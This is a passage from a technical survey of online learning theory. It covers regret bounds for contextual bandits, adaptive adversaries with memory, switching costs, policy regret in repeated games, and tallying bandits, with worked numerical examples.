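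The bound for EXP4 applies to expected regret. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) gives a variant, EXP4.P, with a regret bound of the same order that holds with high probability. The simpler ε-first method, which explores at random for a while and then commits to the policy that looks best, has a regret bound of order T^(2/3)(K ln N)^(1/3), or about 24,000 in the same example.

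McMahan and Streeter point out in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that EXP4 is a poor choice when there are many actions and few experts. With 10,000 actions and 10 experts, its rate over a million steps is about 152,000, while EXP3 run on the experts has a rate of about 4,800. Later bounds also shrink when the experts mostly agree. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) notes that the exact minimax rate is still unknown, whereas for ordinary bandits it is √(KT). If the experts include one for each action that always recommends it, the problem is at least as hard as an ordinary bandit, so the uncertainty in the rate is at most a factor of √(ln N), or about 2.6 for 1,000 experts.

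### SquareCB and the reduction to regression

EXP4 must update a weight for every expert at every step, which is impractical for a class such as all neural networks of a given size. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, avoid this by learning to predict rewards instead of comparing policies. Their algorithm, SquareCB, works with any *online regression* method, meaning one that predicts a number, sees the true value, and updates. In terms of rewards, each step is:

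1. Predict the reward of every action in the current context.
2. Find the action with the highest prediction.
3. Give every other action the probability 1/(K + γg), where g is the amount by which its prediction falls short of the highest and γ is a tuning parameter. The action with the highest prediction gets the remaining probability.
4. Draw an action, observe its reward, and use this result to update the regression.

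The guarantee relies on an inequality that holds at each step. The expected regret is at most 2K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error of the prediction for the chosen action. Suppose the regression underestimates the best action's reward. If the error is small, choosing another action loses little reward. If it is large, SquareCB still tries the best action occasionally, and each try produces a large prediction error that the regression can learn from. The learner therefore cannot keep losing much reward while predicting well.

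Summing over T steps and choosing γ to balance the two terms gives regret of order √(KT·R), where R is the regression's own regret, meaning its total squared error minus that of the best function in its class. The theorem requires *realizability*, meaning the class contains the true mean reward function. For a finite class of F functions, some regression methods guarantee that R is at most 2 ln F, which gives regret of order √(KT ln F), similar to EXP4's rate.

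With two actions, 1,000 functions and a million steps, the regret bound, including constants, is about 43,000 at 95% confidence. For runs shorter than about 1,800 steps, the same formula guarantees nothing. For the million-step run, the recommended γ is about 338, so the learner chooses an action with probability 2.8% if its prediction is 0.1 below the highest, and 19% if it is 0.01 below.

Richer classes slow learning down. If mean reward is a linear function of d features, the rate is √(dKT ln(T/d)). If the only restriction is that reward changes gradually with d features, the best possible rate is T^((1+d)/(2+d)). Ignoring constants, the latter rate over a million steps is 10,000 for one feature and about 316,000 for ten.

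A clear gap between the best and second-best action helps less than in ordinary bandits, where it makes regret logarithmic. For every number of rounds T, Foster and Rakhlin construct a class of at most √(2T) functions in which the best action leads by at least 1/4 in every context and rewards have no noise. Every learner has expected regret of at least √T/16 on some problem in the class. In general, regret can be logarithmic in T only if the bound grows with the number of functions rather than with its logarithm.

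Realizability is a strong assumption, but SquareCB tolerates small violations. If the best function in the class is wrong by up to ε, regret per step rises by at most 5ε√K with a suitable γ. For ε = 0.01 and two actions, this bound is about 0.07 per step, and it does not shrink as T grows.

### What a general reinforcement learner loses in a contextual bandit

A designer who doesn't know whether actions affect later contexts could use an algorithm built for MDPs, but such algorithms usually have worse guarantees. In an *episodic* MDP, which restarts every H steps, no learner can guarantee regret below order √(HSKT), where S is the number of states. *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2018) examines whether an MDP algorithm's regret must still depend on H when the environment is a contextual bandit.

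UBEV-S is a slight variant of an earlier algorithm called UBEV. It extends the idea behind UCB to several steps by planning with overestimates of both rewards and future values. If successive contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the leading term of its regret is of order √(SKT) up to logarithms, which matches the contextual-bandit rate without requiring prior information that the problem is a contextual bandit.

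Errors in estimated transition probabilities affect regret only to the extent that the successor states differ in value. Suppose the learner estimates the probabilities of two successor states as 0.55 and 0.45 when both are really 0.5. If the states are worth 100 and 0 in future reward, its estimate of expected future reward is off by 5. If they are worth 100 and 99, it is off by only 0.05, and if they are worth the same, the error cancels.

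In a general MDP, those values can differ by up to H. In a contextual bandit with independent contexts, they differ by at most 1, because the starting context affects only the first step's reward. UBEV-S scales its exploration bonus with the range of its *estimated* values, which can be much wider at first. But every context keeps coming up whatever the learner does, so the excess range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the least-visited combination of context and chosen action. Errors in the estimated transitions then add regret of order √(SKT), the same order as errors in the estimated rewards, plus lower-order terms. The corresponding term in the bound for a general MDP is H times as large.

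The lower-order terms grow with T only through logarithms, but they can be very large. For UBEV-S they are S²KH^(5/2)/√μ_min and SKH²/μ_min, where μ_min is the probability of the rarest context. With 10 equally likely contexts, two actions and episodes of 10 steps, they total about 220,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The leading term is about 4,500 after a million steps and exceeds them only after about 2.4 billion. The general MDP bound also applies and is tighter at a million steps, where it is about 128,000.

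The EULER algorithm, from *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019), improves on this. It has the same leading term in a contextual bandit and also matches the √(HSKT) lower bound in general MDPs. Its bonus weights the uncertainty about each successor state by that state's estimated probability, so very rare contexts have little effect and μ_min drops out of the bound. In the example, the lower-order terms fall to about 40,000, and the leading term exceeds them after 80 million steps.

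These figures come from upper bounds, and actual regret may be far lower. But in simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that both algorithms had higher regret than a method based on posterior sampling (Thompson sampling extended to MDPs). They attribute the difference to loose confidence bounds.

The result also depends on contexts being independent of each other. Suppose the best action gives a reward of 1 in one context and 0 in the other, and each context persists with probability 0.99 whatever the learner does. Greedy choice is still optimal, but in long episodes the values of the two contexts differ by about 50. EULER's leading term depends on the variance of the next state's value, so in this example that term is about five times √(SKT).

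A small variance does not show that actions are harmless, because the variance is zero in any MDP without randomness, even one where the learner's actions determine every later state. EULER's regret in such MDPs grows only logarithmically with T.

### When the action changes the next context

The following environment has two contexts and breaks the assumption of exogenous contexts.

| Context | Action | Reward | Next context |
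|---|---|---|---|
| Good | a | 1 | Bad |
| Good | b | 0.8 | Good |
| Bad | Either | 0 | Good |

A contextual-bandit learner estimates the immediate reward of each action in each context. In the good context, action a gives more immediate reward than action b, so the learner settles on a. It then alternates between the two contexts and averages 0.5 per step, while always playing b from the good context would average 0.8. Over a million steps, the difference is 300,000 in total reward.

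This learner has no contextual regret, which compares its choices with the best choices in the contexts it actually met. It chose the action with the higher reward in the good context, and no other action would have given a higher reward in the bad one. A learner that always plays b has a contextual regret of 0.2 per step.

The theorem for SquareCB still holds here. Foster and Rakhlin let an adversary choose each context in response to the learner's earlier actions, and an MDP's state is a special case of such a context. The theorem needs only that the mean reward depends on the current context and action, as it does in the table. But a learner that meets the theorem's guarantee must perform badly. Each b in the good context adds 0.2 to contextual regret, and each b raises the total reward by 0.3 above the T/2 that a earns. A learner with contextual regret R therefore earns only about T/2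 + 1.5R. If R is 10,000 after a million steps, the learner earns about 515,000 of the 800,000 available.

More data does not help, because the learner's reward estimates are already correct. A planner that maximizes total reward over only two steps would choose b, since b followed by a gives 1.8 and a followed by any action gives 1. Using an MDP algorithm in a contextual bandit adds regret that becomes negligible per step as T grows, whereas using a contextual-bandit algorithm in an MDP can lose a fixed amount of reward at every step.

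### Testing whether actions affect contexts

Zhang and colleagues test this with data. Their null hypothesis is that, given the current context, the next context has the same distribution for every action. Under the alternative, each action has its own distribution. They put a prior on the unknown probabilities and compute a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probability under the alternative to its probability under the null.

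In the two-context example, suppose the learner has tried each action five times in the good context. Action a led to the bad context every time, and b never did. With uniform priors, these ten transitions have probability 1/36 under the alternative, that actions affect the next context, and 1/2,772 under the null, that they don't. The Bayes factor is therefore 77. Starting from even odds, the probability that actions have no effect falls to about 1.3%.

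A learner that has settled on action a produces no such evidence. If it has never tried action b in the good context, both hypotheses give its data the same probability, and the Bayes factor is exactly 1 however long it runs. After 100 tries of a, a single try of b raises the factor to 51. The test therefore depends on the learner continuing to explore within each context, but it stops exploring as it becomes confident about immediate rewards.

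Their algorithm, BHT-RL, uses the test while it learns. At the start of each episode, it runs a contextual-bandit algorithm with probability equal to the current probability of the null hypothesis, and otherwise an MDP algorithm. In one simulation, an app decides when to send messages that encourage people to walk. A message usually increases walking at once, but it makes a disengaged user more likely to stay disengaged. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of this influence from none to full. BHT-RL consistently did better than whichever of its two component algorithms was wrong for the environment, and it was usually close to the better one. However, at intermediate strengths in the walking simulation, always using the MDP algorithm worked better.

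When BHT-RL uses posterior sampling for both components, the proved bound on its regret, averaged over the prior, is of order HS√(KT) up to logarithms, the same as for ordinary posterior sampling in MDPs. This is H√S times the contextual-bandit rate, so the evidence that BHT-RL does well in contextual bandits comes from simulations.

Weak effects take a lot of data to detect, but they can still reduce reward substantially. If one action leads to a bad context with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.52, a conventional significance test needs about 10,000 tries of each to detect the difference reliably. If entering the bad context forfeits 100 units of later reward, the extra 0.02 reduces expected later reward by 2 units each time, more than any immediate reward could make up for. A high probability for the null hypothesis is therefore not enough to justify a contextual-bandit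 algorithm. The designer also needs some limit on how much reward a change of context could forfeit.

Prior knowledge can reduce the data needed. In the walking simulation, a context consists of the time of day, the weather, the user's engagement and whether the user has met a step goal, which gives 24 combinations. Messages cannot affect the time or the weather, so Zhang and colleagues test only the other two variables. Their method also assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed over time. In records of decisions that people made, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the decision and the next context can make it look as if the action affected that context.

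The test uses only recorded contexts, so it misses any influence that bypasses them. In the waiting example, the reward of B depends on the previous m actions, but there is no context to record, so a test on transitions would find nothing. Detecting that dependence requires testing whether earlier actions help predict the reward once the current context and action are known.

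## Time-varying rewards that remember the last m actions

In the waiting example, the rule that turns recent actions into a reward never changes. An adversary with memory length m may use a different rule at every step. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time. A small investor does not move the market, so m = 0. If each trade costs a fixed commission, the reward also depends on the previous choice, so m = 1.

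The goal is again low policy regret, with the best constant action as the benchmark.

### Why memory needs a limit

Arora and colleagues use a simple adversary to prove that unlimited memory rules out sublinear policy regret. Suppose the learner's first action is y with probability p. The adversary gives a reward of 1 at the first step. After that, it gives every action a reward of 0 if the first action was y, and 1 otherwise.

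The learner loses p(T − 1) on average, while any constant action other than y would have lost nothing, so its policy regret is at least p(T − 1). The adversary can choose y to be the learner's most likely first action, which makes p at least 1/K. With two actions and a million steps, the policy regret is at least about 500,000. The external regret is 0 because the current action never affects the loss.

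This adversary reacts to only one action, but the reaction lasts until the end of the run, so its memory length is T − 1. An adversary with a shorter memory, of length m, can do the same for only m steps, which makes the learner lose at least m/K. For a fixed m, this loss is constant.

Other adversaries target a particular algorithm. Arora and colleagues describe one that runs its own copy of EXP3 and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives that arm. The probabilities then become nearly equal, so EXP3 loses about 1/K per step. A learner that always played the same arm would have had sublinear total loss.

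### Playing each action in batches

When m is finite, Arora and colleagues can convert any bandit algorithm with sublinear external regret into one with sublinear policy regret. They divide the run into batches of τ steps, with τ greater than m:

1. At the start of each batch, ask the original algorithm for an action.
2. Play that action for all τ steps.
3. Give the original algorithm the average reward of the batch, as if the batch had been a single step.

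Let R(J) be a bound on the original algorithm's external regret over J decisions. The first step in bounding the policy regret against a constant action y is to bound how much better the learner could have done by playing y in each batch, with its actual actions in all earlier batches left unchanged. By the original guarantee, this difference is at most τR(T/τ), because there are at most T/τ full batches and each decision lasts τ steps.

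Policy regret uses a different comparison, in which the learner also played y in every earlier batch. After m steps of y within a batch, however, the current action and the m before it are all y, so the reward is the same in both comparisons. Only the first m steps of a batch can differ, each by at most 1, which adds at most Tm/τ over the run. Finally, fewer than τ steps remain after the last full batch. Altogether,

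policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term because the learner changes actions less often, but they give the original algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. If R(J) = C√J, the first term is C√(Tτ). Choosing τ in proportion to T^(1/3) makes both terms of order T^(2/3).

For EXP3, Arora and colleagues use C = √(7K ln K) and obtain a bound of (m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), plus lower-order terms. With two actions and a million steps, batches last about 47 steps, and the bound is about 43,000 for m = 1 and 235,000 for m = 10. If the original regret is of order J^q, the same method gives regret of order T^(1/(2−q)), so J^(3/4) becomes T^(4/5).

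The learner can use these batches without knowing m, but if it does know m, it can ignore the first m rewards of each batch, so that the original algorithm effectively faces an oblivious adversary. It can also choose τ in proportion to m^(2/3)T^(1/3), which makes the bound grow with m^(1/3) instead of m + 1. For m = 10 in the example above, the best τ is about 345, and the bound falls from 235,000 to about 87,000.

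### Batches in the waiting example

In the waiting example with m = 10 and a million steps, ordinary EXP3 starts by choosing A and B with equal probability. The ten actions before a given B are then all B's about once in 1,000 times, so B yields an average reward of about 0.001, while A yields 0.5. EXP3 shifts toward A, which makes long runs of B's even rarer.

With batches of 345 steps, a batch of A's still averages 0.5. After a batch of A's, a batch of B's pays 0 for 10 steps and 1 for the other 335, an average of 0.97. After another batch of B's, it averages 1. EXP3 now receives clearly higher average rewards from B than from A. Always playing B would earn 999,990, so the regret bound guarantees the learner about 913,000 on average, compared with 500,000 for always playing A.

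If batches last 10 steps or fewer, a batch of B's after a batch of A's gives no reward, so B again looks worthless. A learner that doesn't know m can use batches that are too short without noticing. For example, the 47-step batches above are too short for m = 100, and the rule that produced them gives batches of more than 100 steps only when T exceeds about 9.7 million.

### Memory that grows with the length of the run

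The theorem does not require m to stay fixed as T grows. Suppose that m = T^a for some a between 0 and 1, and that the learner knows m. The following calculation uses the same bound. With τ in proportion to m^(2/3)T^(1/3) = T^((1+2a)/3), the first two terms are both of order

m^(1/3)T^(2/3) = T^((2+a)/3).

The theorem also requires τ > m, which holds for large T because (1 + 2a)/3 > a whenever a < 1. The last term, τ, is smaller than the other two, so policy regret is sublinear for every a < 1. The last column of the table shows how long a run must be before this rate falls to 0.01 per step. All figures ignore constants.

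| a | m at T = 1,000,000 | Regret rate | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Steps until regret is 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 10⁶ |
| 1/4 | 32 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | T^(11/12) | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 0.9 | 251,000 | T^(29/30) | 631,000 | 10⁶⁰ |

For a close to 1, the sublinear bound is thus informative only for runs far longer than any real one. The learner also needs at least a rough estimate of m. With the batch length that ignores m, the bound is of order mT^(2/3) = T^(a+2/3), which is sublinear only for a below 1/3.

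At a = 1, sublinear regret is impossible. An adversary whose memory covers half the run can penalize the learner for its first action for T/2 steps, so regret is at least T/(2K). For smaller a, the same construction gives only a lower bound of order T^a, which does not settle whether T^((2+a)/3) is the best possible rate.

### Why T^(2/3) is the best possible rate

Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better algorithm could reach √T. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) shows that no algorithm can. Its adversary is oblivious except that it adds 1 to the learner's loss each time the learner changes action, so its memory length is 1. Halving all the losses keeps them between 0 and 1 and changes only the constant in the bound. Larger memories include this case, so the lower bound holds for every m ≥ 1.

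The idea is easiest to see in the earlier two-action construction by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. The loss of action 1 follows a random walk, changing at each step by a new random amount of typical size 1. The loss of action 2 is either always ε above that of action 1 or always ε below it, and the learner does not know which.

While the learner stays with one action, it sees only the changes in the walk, which are the same for both actions. The difference ε between the actions shows up only when it switches, as a small shift added to a much larger random change. The learner therefore needs about 1/ε² switches to find the better action, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it makes far fewer, it plays the worse action about half the time and loses about εT/2. When ε = T^(−1/3), both losses are of order T^(2/3). With a million steps, ε is 0.01, so the learner loses about 10,000 by switching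 enough to identify the better action, or about 5,000 by not identifying it.

The losses in this construction cannot stay between 0 and 1, because a random walk typically moves about √T, or 1,000, from its starting point over a million steps. Much smaller random changes would keep the losses in range, but would make the difference ε easy to detect. Independent noise at each step would also keep them in range, but the learner could average it out by repeating one action many times and then the other, and could compare the two averages after only one switch.

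Dekel and colleagues solve this with a *multi-scale random walk*, in which the noise at each step equals the noise at an earlier step plus a new random amount. The earlier step's number is the current step's number with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0. Step 180, for example, is 10110100 in binary, so it builds on step 176, which is 10110000. Step 176 builds on 160, 160 on 128, and 128 on 0. The noise at step 180 is therefore a sum of only four random amounts.

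A learner can learn about ε by comparing a step with the earlier step it builds on, but only if it switched actions between the two. The proof therefore needs few such pairs of steps to span any one switch. It also needs each sum to contain few random amounts. The table gives both numbers for a million steps.

| Noise | Most random amounts in one sum | Most pairs on either side of one switch |
|---|---|---|
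| Independent | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary random walk | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Multi-scale random walk | At most 20 | At most 20 |

With this noise, every learner has regret of at least K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T) against some sequence of losses. This bound grows at the same rate as batched EXP3's regret, up to logarithmic factors, but its constant is very small. For two actions and a million steps, the bound is only about 6. It exceeds the minimax lower bound for ordinary bandits, √(2T)/20, only after about 400 trillion steps. The version with drifting losses has a better constant, with a bound of T^(2/3)/40, or 250 at a million steps.

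Dekel and colleagues also show that a switching cost of c instead of 1 multiplies the lower bound by c^(1/3). An adversary with memory m can make the learner lose about m steps of reward for a switch, as in the waiting example, so the factor m^(1/3) in the batching bound may be unavoidable. This is not a proof, because an adversary that spreads the loss over m steps might also reveal more to the learner, or take away less reward when several switches come close together.

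It also follows that if a bandit algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α when switching is free, some sequence of losses forces it to switch about T^(2(1−α)) times, up to logarithmic factors. For EXP3, α is 1/2, so some losses make it switch on a nearly constant fraction of steps. Arora and colleagues had asked whether EXP3 might have low policy regret without batching, but with a switching cost, its policy regret can grow almost in proportion to T.

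### When the learner sees every action's reward

In an ordinary bandit, seeing every action's reward improves regret only by a factor that depends on the number of actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that with switching costs, seeing every reward changes how fast regret grows with T. Their table of rates, without logarithms, follows.

| Adversary | Learner sees every action's reward | Learner sees only its own reward |
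|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious with a switching cost | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Any with m = 1 | Between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Any with a fixed m of 2 or more | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

Over a million steps, regret of √T adds up to 1,000, or 0.001 per step, while regret of T^(2/3) adds up to 10,000, or 0.01 per step. At the T^(2/3) rate, a learner needs a billion steps to bring its regret down to 0.001 per step.

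With a switching cost, a learner that sees every reward can compare the actions without switching between them, and known algorithms then need only about √T switches. With m = 2, an adversary can remove this advantage by delaying the rewards and switching costs by one step, so that the reward at step t depends on the action at step t − 1 and on whether the learner switched at that step. This reward is the same for every current action, so seeing the rewards of all current actions adds no information. The learner would need to know what it would have earned after different past actions. With this information, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call counterfactual feedback, regret of about √T is possible again.

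The T^(2/3) rate for bandit feedback with switching costs also depends on noise that is correlated across time. If each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner can achieve regret of order √T, up to a tiny factor, by playing in a few long phases and dropping clearly worse actions after each one. With two actions and a million steps, the phases of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues require at most 10 switches.

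### Repeated games and a tit-for-tat opponent

An adversary with memory is also a natural model of another player. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. To complete the example, suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

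The opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then repeating the learner's previous action. The learner's reward depends only on its current action and the one before, so m = 1.

| Learner's previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (or first step) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Defect | 0 | 0.2 |

Over a million steps, always cooperating earns 600,000 and always defecting earns about 200,000. Always cooperating has no policy regret, but its external regret is 400,000, because defecting would have earned 1 at every step if the opponent had kept cooperating. Always defecting has no external regret and a policy regret of about 400,000.

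No strategy keeps both external regret and policy regret sublinear here. Suppose the learner cooperates n times. Each time, defecting would have earned at least 0.2 more given the same past, so external regret is at least 0.2n. The learner's reward can exceed 0.2 only at the first step or just after cooperating, and by at most 0.8. Its total reward is at most 0.2T + 0.8(n + 1), so its policy regret is at least 0.4T − 0.8(n + 1). If n grows more slowly than T, policy regret is linear, and otherwise external regret is not sublinear.

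*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two measures can conflict in this way for every fixed memory length of at least 2. In its example for m = 2, if the learner's last two actions were both 1, it earns a reward of 1/2 for playing 1 again and a reward of 1 for playing 0. Otherwise it earns 0. Repeating the sequence 1, 1, 0 has no external regret but averages 1/3, while always playing 1 averages 1/2. The main text also gives a simpler description, in which the two actions are interchangeable, but it appears to be mistaken. Under that rule, repeating 0, 0, 1, 1 averages 1/2, the same as a constant action, and has neither kind of regret.

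The conflict can disappear if the opponent is also a learning algorithm. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm *stable* if changing the last m actions it observed has little effect on its choices on average. EXP3 is stable because each observation changes its probabilities only slightly, whereas tit-for-tat can change completely after one action. If both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. For two EXP3 players, the bound is of order m√T.

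This result is weaker than it sounds, because its policy regret replaces only the learner's last m actions with a constant action. An opponent that learns slowly barely reacts to m actions, so the comparison misses most of its eventual response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players with sublinear external regret defect almost all the time and get about 0.2 each, when they could have had 0.6. If their algorithms are stable, they still have low external and policy regret. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* criticizes the stability condition because it excludes opponents that respond strongly to recent play.

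### When an opponent's short memory has lasting effects

The same paper argues that bounded memory is often too strict an assumption for games, even when every player's strategy uses only recent moves. Consider an opponent that cooperates only if *both* players cooperated in the previous round. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every round after that. The opponent looks back only one round, but the learner's reward depends on whether the learner has ever defected, so no finite m is large enough.

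No learner can do well against both this opponent and one that always cooperates, because the two behave identically until the learner first defects. Until then, the learner loses 0.4 per step against the opponent that always cooperates, and after that it loses about 0.4 per step against the other. No matter when it first defects, it therefore loses at least about 0.2T against one of them.

*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2011) excludes such opponents by assuming that the adversary periodically forgets everything. This models a series of temporary opponents, such as tourists who each stay in a town for a week. In the paper's example, a police chief decides each day whether to inspect traffic heavily or lightly, and drivers decide whether to speed. The chief's rewards are as follows.

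| Inspection | Drivers speed | Drivers do not speed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Light | 0.2 | 1 |

Light inspection gives the chief a higher reward whatever the drivers do, so a chief with low external regret must eventually choose it almost every day. If drivers respond by speeding, the chief gets 0.2 per day. Suppose each tourist drives slowly on the first day, and afterwards speeds unless there has been a heavy inspection during their visit. One heavy inspection at the start of each week then gives the chief 0.7 on that day and 1 on each of the other six, an average of 0.96. If tourists speed on their first day instead, the average is 0.88.

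In a *bounded-memory game*, the reward may also depend on the outcomes of the last m rounds. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that competes with a set of N strategies, each of which can react to these outcomes. It treats a block of T^(1/4) rounds as one round of an ordinary repeated game. Its average regret is below

(m + 4√(N log N))/T^(1/4),

so total regret is of order T^(3/4). With m = 7 and N = 10, the bound is about 0.83 per round after a million rounds, and it takes about 5 billion rounds to reach 0.1.

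Competing with larger sets of strategies is much harder. In the traffic example, seven days of heavy or light inspections have 128 possible histories, so there are 2¹²⁸ ways to choose an inspection level for each history. Assuming the standard conjecture that the complexity classes NP and RP are different, Blocki and colleagues prove that when players see only outcomes and not each other's actions, no efficient algorithm can compete with all such strategies in every bounded-memory game, even against an oblivious adversary. When the players also see each other's actions, an efficient algorithm can get close to the best fixed strategy against an oblivious adversary, but its average regret approaches a small constant instead of 0.

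Research on *Markov games*, repeated games with changing states, has returned to the policy regret of Arora and colleagues. In these games, the learner chooses a whole policy for each episode. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* assumes that the opponent responds to recent policies by a fixed rule, so its response stops changing once the learner repeats a policy often enough. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) notes that each change of policy adds a constant to policy regret if the opponent remembers earlier policies. Its algorithm therefore rarely changes policies, for the same reason that batching works in a bandit.

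### Is a constant action too weak a benchmark?

Low policy regret guarantees little reward if every constant action performs badly. In the example by Malik and colleagues, an action gives a reward of 1 only if the learner did not play it on the previous step. Repeating one action therefore yields a total reward of 1 over the whole run, while alternating between actions yields 1 at every step.

Batching makes this worse. A batched learner can receive a reward only at the first step of each batch, so with 47-step batches it earns at most about 21,000 of the 1,000,000 available. The theorem still holds, but the batching that achieves its guarantee prevents the learner from alternating. The traffic example has a milder version of the same problem. Against tourists who drive slowly on the first day, the best constant action, heavy inspection every day, earns 0.7, while one heavy inspection a week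 earns 0.96.

Arora and colleagues partly answer this objection by extending their theorem to benchmarks that switch actions up to s times. Each switch affects at most one batch, so it adds at most τ to the regret. Using a variant of EXP3 designed for such benchmarks, they get a regret bound of (m + 1)(7Ks ln(KT))^(1/3)T^(2/3), plus lower-order terms. With two actions, m = 1 and a million steps, the leading term is about 253,000 for 10 switches and exceeds T beyond about 600 switches. The bound is therefore uninformative for the alternating sequence, which switches 999,999 times.

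Another option is to compare the learner with strategies that react to the history. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* defines *repeated policy regret* this way, and under this measure two tit-for-tat players have sublinear regret while each getting 0.6 per round. But it proves that sublinear repeated policy regret is impossible without limits on how much the benchmark strategy changes over time, and on how much both the benchmark and the opponents depend on the distant past. Finding the best strategy is also computationally harder, because the reward is no longer a convex function of the strategy.

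Sometimes playing one constant action does as well, or nearly as well, as the best sequence of actions. In the waiting example, no sequence beats always playing B. Against tit-for-tat with the rewards above, always cooperating comes within 0.4 of the best possible total over the whole run, since the only improvement is to defect at the last step. A designer who has reason to expect that repeating one action is close to optimal can therefore treat a policy regret bound as roughly a bound on the gap to the best possible total.

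Without such knowledge, no learner can compete with a much stronger benchmark, such as the best sequence of actions, if rewards can change arbitrarily. In the coin-flip example for bandits, every learner falls short of the best sequence by T/2 on average, even though m = 0. A learner can compete with the best sequence when the reward is a fixed function of the last m actions, because what it learns about a sequence then remains true.

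## A fixed reward function of the last m actions

In the alternating example of Malik and colleagues, an action gives a reward of 1 only if the learner did not play it at the previous step, so the memory length is m = 1. A learner that always repeats one action has no policy regret but a complete policy regret of T − 1.

Because the reward function never changes, a learner can discover that alternating is better. If it plays A, A, B, B, A, it observes the reward of all four pairs of successive actions and loses 2 units of reward. It can then alternate for the rest of the run, so its complete policy regret is 2 for any T. From here on, "regret" means complete policy regret.

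### Learning every combination of actions

The same approach works for larger m, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The reward depends on the current action and the m before it, which gives K^(m+1) combinations, or 2,048 for K = 2 and m = 10. A de Bruijn sequence of 2,058 actions contains every possible string of 11 actions exactly once. If rewards have no noise, a learner that plays this sequence learns the whole reward function and can work out the best sequence for the full run. It then switches to the best sequence partway through, and after 10 more steps it collects the same rewards as a learner that had followed that sequence from the start. Its regret is therefore at most 2,068.

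If rewards are noisy, the learner has to try combinations repeatedly. It can treat the problem as an MDP whose state is the last m actions. With K = 2 actions and m = 10, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Each step removes the oldest action and adds the newest, so the learner knows all the transitions in advance and only has to learn the rewards.

General MDP algorithms do not use this. According to a comparison in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, the regret bound of UCRL2, a well-known example, has a term of order mK^(m+1/2)√T in this setting. For K = 2 and m = 10, this term is about 14,500√T even without constants and logarithms, so it exceeds T until T reaches about 210 million steps.

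### A hidden sequence makes the exponential cost unavoidable

No algorithm can remove the exponential dependence on m in general. Malik and colleagues prove this with an environment that works like a combination lock. It has two actions and a secret sequence of m actions, drawn at random. The reward is 1 if the learner takes the first action immediately after playing the secret sequence, and 0 otherwise.

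A learner that knows the sequence can enter it repeatedly and earn at least 1 every m + 1 steps. Otherwise, the learner has to guess, and each step tests one candidate sequence, the m actions just played. A failed test rules out only that sequence, so the probability of having found the right one after n steps is at most n/2ᵐ.

For m = 10, even the best learner takes about 512 steps on average to find the rewarded sequence, and loses about 47 units of reward in doing so. For m = 30, there are about a billion candidate sequences. Over a million steps, the learner has less than a 0.1% chance of receiving any reward, while a learner that knew the sequence would collect about 32,000 units. In general, the regret is at least of order min(2ᵐ, T)/m. Seeing the rewards of both actions at every step does not help, because both rewards depend on the same m previous actions.

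The waiting example also gives reward only after a particular sequence of m actions, but it is much easier because that sequence repeats a single action. A learner that tries only such sequences has just K candidates to test. Every positive result below relies on a similar restriction.

### Tallying bandits, where only the number of recent plays matters

In a *tallying bandit*, an action's reward depends on how many times the learner has played it in the last m + 1 steps, counting the current one. The order of those plays does not matter, and neither do the other actions. Malik and colleagues give the example of an agency that assigns a repetitive task to one of several workers, whose accuracy depends on how many tasks they have recently done.

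The alternating example is a tallying bandit, since an action gives a reward of 1 if its count is 1 and 0 if its count is 2. The waiting example is also a tallying bandit, since B gives a reward only if its count is m + 1. The combination lock is not, because its reward depends on the order of the actions.

Each action has m + 1 possible counts, so the learner has (m + 1)K rewards to learn instead of K^(m+1). For K = 2 and m = 10, that is 22 instead of 2,048. Without noise, playing each action 11 times in a row reveals all 22 rewards. The total regret is then of order mK, and no learner can improve on that order.

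Noise makes the problem harder. A learner could first estimate all the rewards and then commit to the best sequence, but this gives regret of order T^(2/3). Malik and colleagues reduce it to order √T by exploring only with sequences that might still be optimal. They first prove that some sequence that repeats every √T steps is nearly optimal. The algorithm starts with all such sequences as candidates and proceeds in rounds:

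1. For each action and each count, find the remaining candidate in which that action occurs most often with that count.
2. Play this candidate for a while without recording anything, so that earlier actions drop out of the memory. Then play it for the same number of steps again and record the rewards for that action and count.
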